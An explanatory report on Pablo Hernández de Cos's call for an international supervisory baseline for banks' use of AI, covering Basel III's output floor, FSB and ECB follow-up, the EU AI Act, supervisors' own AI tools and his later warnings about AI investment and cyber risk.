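A shared baseline also discourages countries from competing through looser rules. Suppose one country makes its banks test their loan models against a recession worse than any in their data, and its neighbour doesn't. Banks in the first country may have to charge more for risky loans, lose customers to the neighbour's banks and press their government to drop the test. Hernández de Cos warned of this kind of "race to the bottom" in *Streamlining financial regulation while safeguarding stability and tackling new risks* (2026), a lecture he gave in Geneva as head of the BIS. The stricter country could still suffer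 if the neighbour's banks failed, because its own banks may have lent to them.

His reported remarks from Washington do not explain what the baseline would contain. It could have been a Basel standard for members to write into law, guidance for supervisors, or just a set of common definitions. He is not reported to have said which uses of AI it should cover, what tests a model should pass, who should draft it or by when. The lack of detail was understandable in a speech that gave only his own views, but it makes progress on his request hard to measure, because an authority could claim to be collaborating after attending a few conferences.

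### Reception in April 2024

The press did not lead with cooperation, although it was in the speech's title. Jones's report for Reuters began with what banks had to do. Central Banking led with flawed models and stated in its headline that banks' AI models "are flawed". Hernández de Cos had been more tentative about the consequences.

GRC World Forums, a trade site for compliance staff, used much the same quotations as Reuters. It also quoted Matt Kelly, a compliance specialist, who thought companies lacked people able to handle the computing, auditing and legal sides of AI together. But Kelly was talking about businesses in general, not responding to the speech.

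The speech seems to have drawn very little published response from banks, other officials or scholars. The clearest later citation is by Hernández de Cos himself, in a footnote in the Geneva lecture to a remark that AI trading programs might end up colluding. One likely reason for the limited response is that he proposed no specific rule, so the bankers in his audience had nothing to oppose. They could agree that AI risks belonged in daily risk management, and many would have said they already included them.

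### The Basel III dispute

Banks fought specific rules much harder. When Hernández de Cos called for full adoption of Basel III the next day, American banks were arguing that its final part would reduce lending, according to Reuters. Banks in the European Union had obtained temporary waivers from some of the rules. He made this appeal a year after the forced takeover of Credit Suisse and the failure of several American banks, when the case for strong common standards should have been relatively easy to make.

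A baseline for AI would probably be harder to agree on. Basel III followed a crisis that cost taxpayers a great deal, and its main requirements are numbers a supervisor can check. AI has not yet caused a banking crisis, and many of the qualities supervisors want from it have no agreed measure. If the Committee required every loan model to be "explainable", the banks in the ECB's workshops could all claim to comply while meaning different things by the word.

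Even slow agreement can achieve a lot. In Geneva, Hernández de Cos said that large international banks' best-quality capital had risen from less than 10% of their risk-weighted assets (loans and investments adjusted for risk) in 2011 to 14.3%. Banks built up much of this capital while countries were still arguing over the last part of Basel III. In March 2026, nearly two years after the Washington speech, he was still asking for "full and consistent implementation".

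The unfinished part of Basel III also bears directly on AI, although he is not reported to have made the connection. It includes a limit on how far a bank's own models, whether traditional scorecards or the latest AI, can lower its capital requirement. Once the limit is fully in force, a bank must calculate its risk-weighted assets as at least 72.5% of what the Committee's standard formulas would give. If those formulas implied that a bank needed €4 billion of capital, but its own models, trained on calm years, implied only €2 billion, the limit would raise the requirement to €2.9 billion.

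So a country that adopts Basel III in full already has some protection against over-optimistic models, without having to define AI. This protection does not stop a bank from charging too little for its loans, and it makes no difference to a bank that already uses the standard formulas. But it may do more to address the problem Hernández de Cos described than a general statement about responsible AI.

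### What authorities did next

In May 2024, the Basel Committee published *Digitalisation of finance*, the study Hernández de Cos had promised. Central Banking's *Basel Committee on Banking Supervision* page describes it as the Committee's first report on the risks of financial technology since 2018. The report gave supervisors a shared account of what banks were doing and what might go wrong, but it created no new standard. Erik Thedéen, governor of Sweden's central bank, succeeded Hernández de Cos as chair soon afterwards.

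Denis Beau, first deputy governor of the Bank of France, made the next call for cooperation in his July 2024 Zurich speech, *Artificial intelligence evolution and outcomes*. He asked authorities to share what worked and to build "a coherent AI supervision framework". He was optimistic because many countries were expressing similar concerns. He also wanted financial supervisors to work with the authorities responsible for competition, cyber security, fundamental rights and the green transition.

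This proposal was wider than the one reported from Washington, for good reasons. A banking supervisor can tell a bank to prepare for the loss of its AI provider, but usually has no power to make the AI market less concentrated. Beau feared that if large general-purpose models took over every task, they could create a monopoly or a market with only a few sellers, adding to the existing concentration in the cloud market. A competition authority may be able to act against that. But Beau's plea brought no new rules either.

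The Financial Stability Board took on the job of gathering information. The Board brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators from the world's main economies and, like the Basel Committee, cannot make law. In October 2025 it published a report on how authorities monitor the use of AI in finance, which identified two basic problems, gaps in the authorities' data and a lack of common definitions. If one country counts a fraud filter as AI and another counts only language models, nobody can add up their figures to find out how dependent banks have become on AI. The BIS published its own report for the G20 governments that month, on how central banks could use AI in their work. Both reports mainly provided shared information.

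In December 2025 the Basel Committee issued *Principles for the sound management of third-party risk*. Hernández de Cos cited them in Geneva when he discussed banks' reliance on a small number of outside providers. The principles apply to suppliers in general, so they should cover a company that rents out a language model, but they don't set a baseline for AI itself. A model that a bank builds in-house from its own lending records can be just as badly misspecified as a rented one, and principles about suppliers would do little to fix it.

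The Financial Stability Board has also consulted on a report about "sound practices" for financial firms that adopt AI. The report is probably the closest any international body has come to the baseline that Hernández de Cos requested, but its practices are only advice, which countries can ignore. AEPROSER, a Spanish association of outsourcing firms, broadly agreed with the Board's account of the benefits and risks in its reply, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. The association said the risks included poor governance, faulty models, dependence on outside firms and cyber attacks.

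### The faster response to cyber risk

Authorities moved faster in 2026, when new AI models became much better at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. In May, the AI company Anthropic briefed the Financial Stability Board on its model Claude Mythos Preview. In a Funcas paper, the economist Francisco Rodríguez Fernández reported that the model had passed 83.1% of the tasks in CyberGym, a test of whether an AI system can reproduce known software flaws. He argued that models had crossed a threshold and that cyber risk was no longer just a problem for individual firms.

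The briefing shared information, but a supervisor soon acted on the same kind of risk. In July the ECB told the largest banks to prepare a plan for the risks of advanced AI before the end of October, according to Europa Press' *El BCE exige a la banca un plan frente a los riesgos* (2026). This was stronger than guidance, since the ECB directly supervises these banks and can follow up with any that do not respond. But it was not a new law, and it applied only to banks the ECB supervises.

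Less than six months passed between the briefing and the deadline, but more than two and a half years after the Washington speech, there is still no common international test of how banks' AI models would perform in a bust. The difference is not very surprising, because a supervisor can see a model break into software today and ask a bank whether it has fixed the same flaw, while nobody can show in the same way that a loan model will fail in a future recession. A bank asked to prepare for a recession can reply that its model has worked well so far.

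In a July 2026 note, Funcas argued that since 2022 rules and supervision had moved from discussing what AI might do to setting concrete expectations about how banks govern it. The ECB had also shown interest in training banks' directors and senior managers to oversee AI. This matches the Washington speech's request to banks fairly well, because somebody on the board has to be able to question a model before the bank can include it in ordinary risk management.

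### Binding rules from outside Basel

The clearest binding rules on banks' AI came from the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. Beau called it the world's first binding text on "trustworthy AI". The Act classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, but exempts those used to detect fraud. The high-risk category would therefore include the kind of model that turned down Marta, the courier in the earlier example, but not one that only checked her card for suspicious payments.

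National authorities will have to supervise such systems once banks start using them. In its supervision report for 2024, the Banco de España said it expected to do this for loans to individuals in Spain and had begun preparing. The work would include checking whether banks' models comply with the Act and exchanging information with similar authorities abroad. For loan models, the banking supervisor must also report incidents to the ECB.

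The Act therefore legally requires some of the cooperation that Hernández de Cos wanted, but it mainly protects people's safety and rights. A loan model could be fair to every applicant, come with accurate explanations and still underestimate how many would default in a recession. The Act also doesn't apply to a bank's lending in New York or Singapore, so it can't serve as a worldwide baseline.

### Whether supervisors are ready

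Hernández de Cos had also told authorities to "adjust", which they can't do without staff who understand the technology. Beau thought the best way to learn about it was to use it. The Bank of France had built LUCIA, a tool that analyses large volumes of bank transactions and helps inspectors judge how well a bank's own models detect money laundering. France's banking supervisor had also held a three-day event with the central bank's innovation centre to try out generative AI on supervisory tasks.

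A tool like LUCIA lets supervisors check a bank's results. Suppose a bank's model flags 200 accounts as suspicious, and the supervisor's tool, running on the same transactions, flags those 200 and 300 more. The supervisor does not yet know which is right, but can ask the bank about the extra 300. Without its own tool, the supervisor would depend much more on the bank's description of how well its model works.

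Supervisors may come to rely on the same outside models as banks and miss the same problems. Beau suggested that the more critical a task is, the more a central bank should do for itself. His main concern was confidentiality, because some central bank data are too sensitive to store on an outside company's cloud, but the rule would also reduce supervisors' reliance on the models banks use. Following it would be expensive for a small country's supervisor, which is a practical argument for sharing tools as well as opinions.

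Other officials made similar appeals. Hyun Song Shin of the BIS saw "an urgent need" for central banks to form a "community of practice" on AI, PYMNTS reported in 2024. Aino Bunge, a deputy governor of Sweden's central bank, said the following year that "standing by and watching is not an option", according to the Riksbank's *BIS Innovation Summit 2025* (2025). Bunge argued that central banks could not manage AI's risks unless they kept up with it. Both officials were mostly talking about central banks cooperating on their own use of AI, which is easier to arrange than common rules for banks because no country loses business by teaching another how to use a language model.

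Practical help for supervisors has arrived gradually. By December 2025 the BIS (2025) was promoting a framework for training "tech-savvy supervisors" who could keep up with changing technology. The ECB's workshops with banks served a similar purpose, since supervisors could question the people who worked with the models as well as those who wrote the bank's policies. In October 2026 the BIS published Cova's *AI readiness in central banks* (2026), which attributes central banks' growing interest in AI to the wide range of work it could support. But a central bank that uses AI to draft summaries may still be unable to tell whether a commercial bank's loan model will remain reliable in a recession.

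### His views since 2025

As head of the BIS, Hernández de Cos has kept the core of his 2024 warning. In Geneva he said that AI could increase model risk, make firms behave alike and make chains of decisions harder to follow. Under stress, he said, this could speed up herding and procyclical behaviour. He thought the danger was greatest when firms trained their models on similar data or gave them similar goals, a step that was missing from the reported argument in Washington.

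He also said that trade disputes, ageing populations and changing supply chains were altering the economy, so "historical relationships may be less reliable guides to future performance". He was not talking specifically about AI, but if he is right, models that rely on historical patterns may become less accurate even without a financial crisis.

In Geneva he was more positive about AI's benefits than he had been in Washington, saying that it "can materially enhance efficiency and insight" and help supervisors too. He was also more interested in simplifying rules. The Basel standards had grown to about 1,850 pages, and he asked whether simple rules of thumb might sometimes work better than complex methods. He cited estimates that reporting to supervisors accounts for about 1.5% of European banks' total operating costs. As an example of how technology could help, he mentioned Project Mandala,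 a BIS scheme to turn compliance procedures into a common computer protocol.

Hernández de Cos still wanted common minimum standards, but said that this "does not mean full harmonisation". He saw room for more international guidance on how supervisors do their jobs, and supported the Basel Committee's growing emphasis on guidance and toolkits. He did not repeat the call for a regulatory baseline specifically for AI. Relying on guidance may be more realistic for a technology that changes every few months, since Basel III took years to agree and adopt. But supervisors in different countries may apply guidance very differently, as he acknowledged about supervision in general.

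By the summer of 2026 he was more concerned about the AI industry than about banks' models. In *Strengthening foundations for the future* (2026), a speech to the BIS annual meeting in June, he listed advances in AI under "progress" and the financial risks of "AI exuberance" under "peril". He explained those risks in Mumbai in September. The five largest technology companies were set to spend more than $1 trillion on AI over 2025 and 2026, and the industry expected annual worldwide investment to rise from about $500 billion to between $3 trillion and $4 trillion by 2030. The largest firms were spending more than their businesses brought in, so they were borrowing more, increasingly from lenders outside the banking system.

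Hernández de Cos was particularly concerned about "circular financing". For example, a chipmaker buys a stake in an AI company, and the AI company promises to buy the chipmaker's chips. The chipmaker's sales then depend partly on money it supplied, and outsiders may struggle to tell how much real demand there is. He compared the AI boom with the British railway mania of the 1840s and the dotcom surge of the 1990s, when investors put too much money into technologies that proved important. He thought a crash could do more damage than in the past because households now hold more of their wealth in shares, but he did not predict one.

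The other danger he named in Mumbai was cyber attacks. He thought AI might favour attackers, who need to find only one weakness, over defenders, who have to protect everything. He did not return to banks' loan models or to how they would perform over a full cycle. So Reuters' *AI boom poses new financial stability risks, BIS head says* (2026) led with the scale of AI spending, whereas its Washington report had led with the duties of banks. Hernández de Cos still ended with international cooperation, but now described it as a way for central banks "to learn from one another's experience", which requires much less of them than agreeing on rules.

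His Mumbai speech alone does not show that he had dropped the earlier concern. It was about AI's effects on the whole economy, and he had repeated the concern in Geneva only six months before. In October he was still discussing AI, along with non-bank risk and digital tokens, in an interview for Hinge's *BIS's Hernández de Cos on AI, non-bank risk and tokenisation* (2026).

His next job, as president of the ECB, will give him more power. He could only ask countries to act when he was at the Basel Committee and the BIS, but he will now chair the council that formally adopts the ECB's supervisory decisions, although a separate board prepares them. He and his colleagues could require the euro area's largest banks to show how their AI models would perform in a bust, but he would still need other authorities to agree for banks elsewhere. Xinhua's *Eurozone countries agree to nominate Spain's Hernandez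 de Cos as next ECB* (2026) reported that the term is eight years and cannot be renewed.
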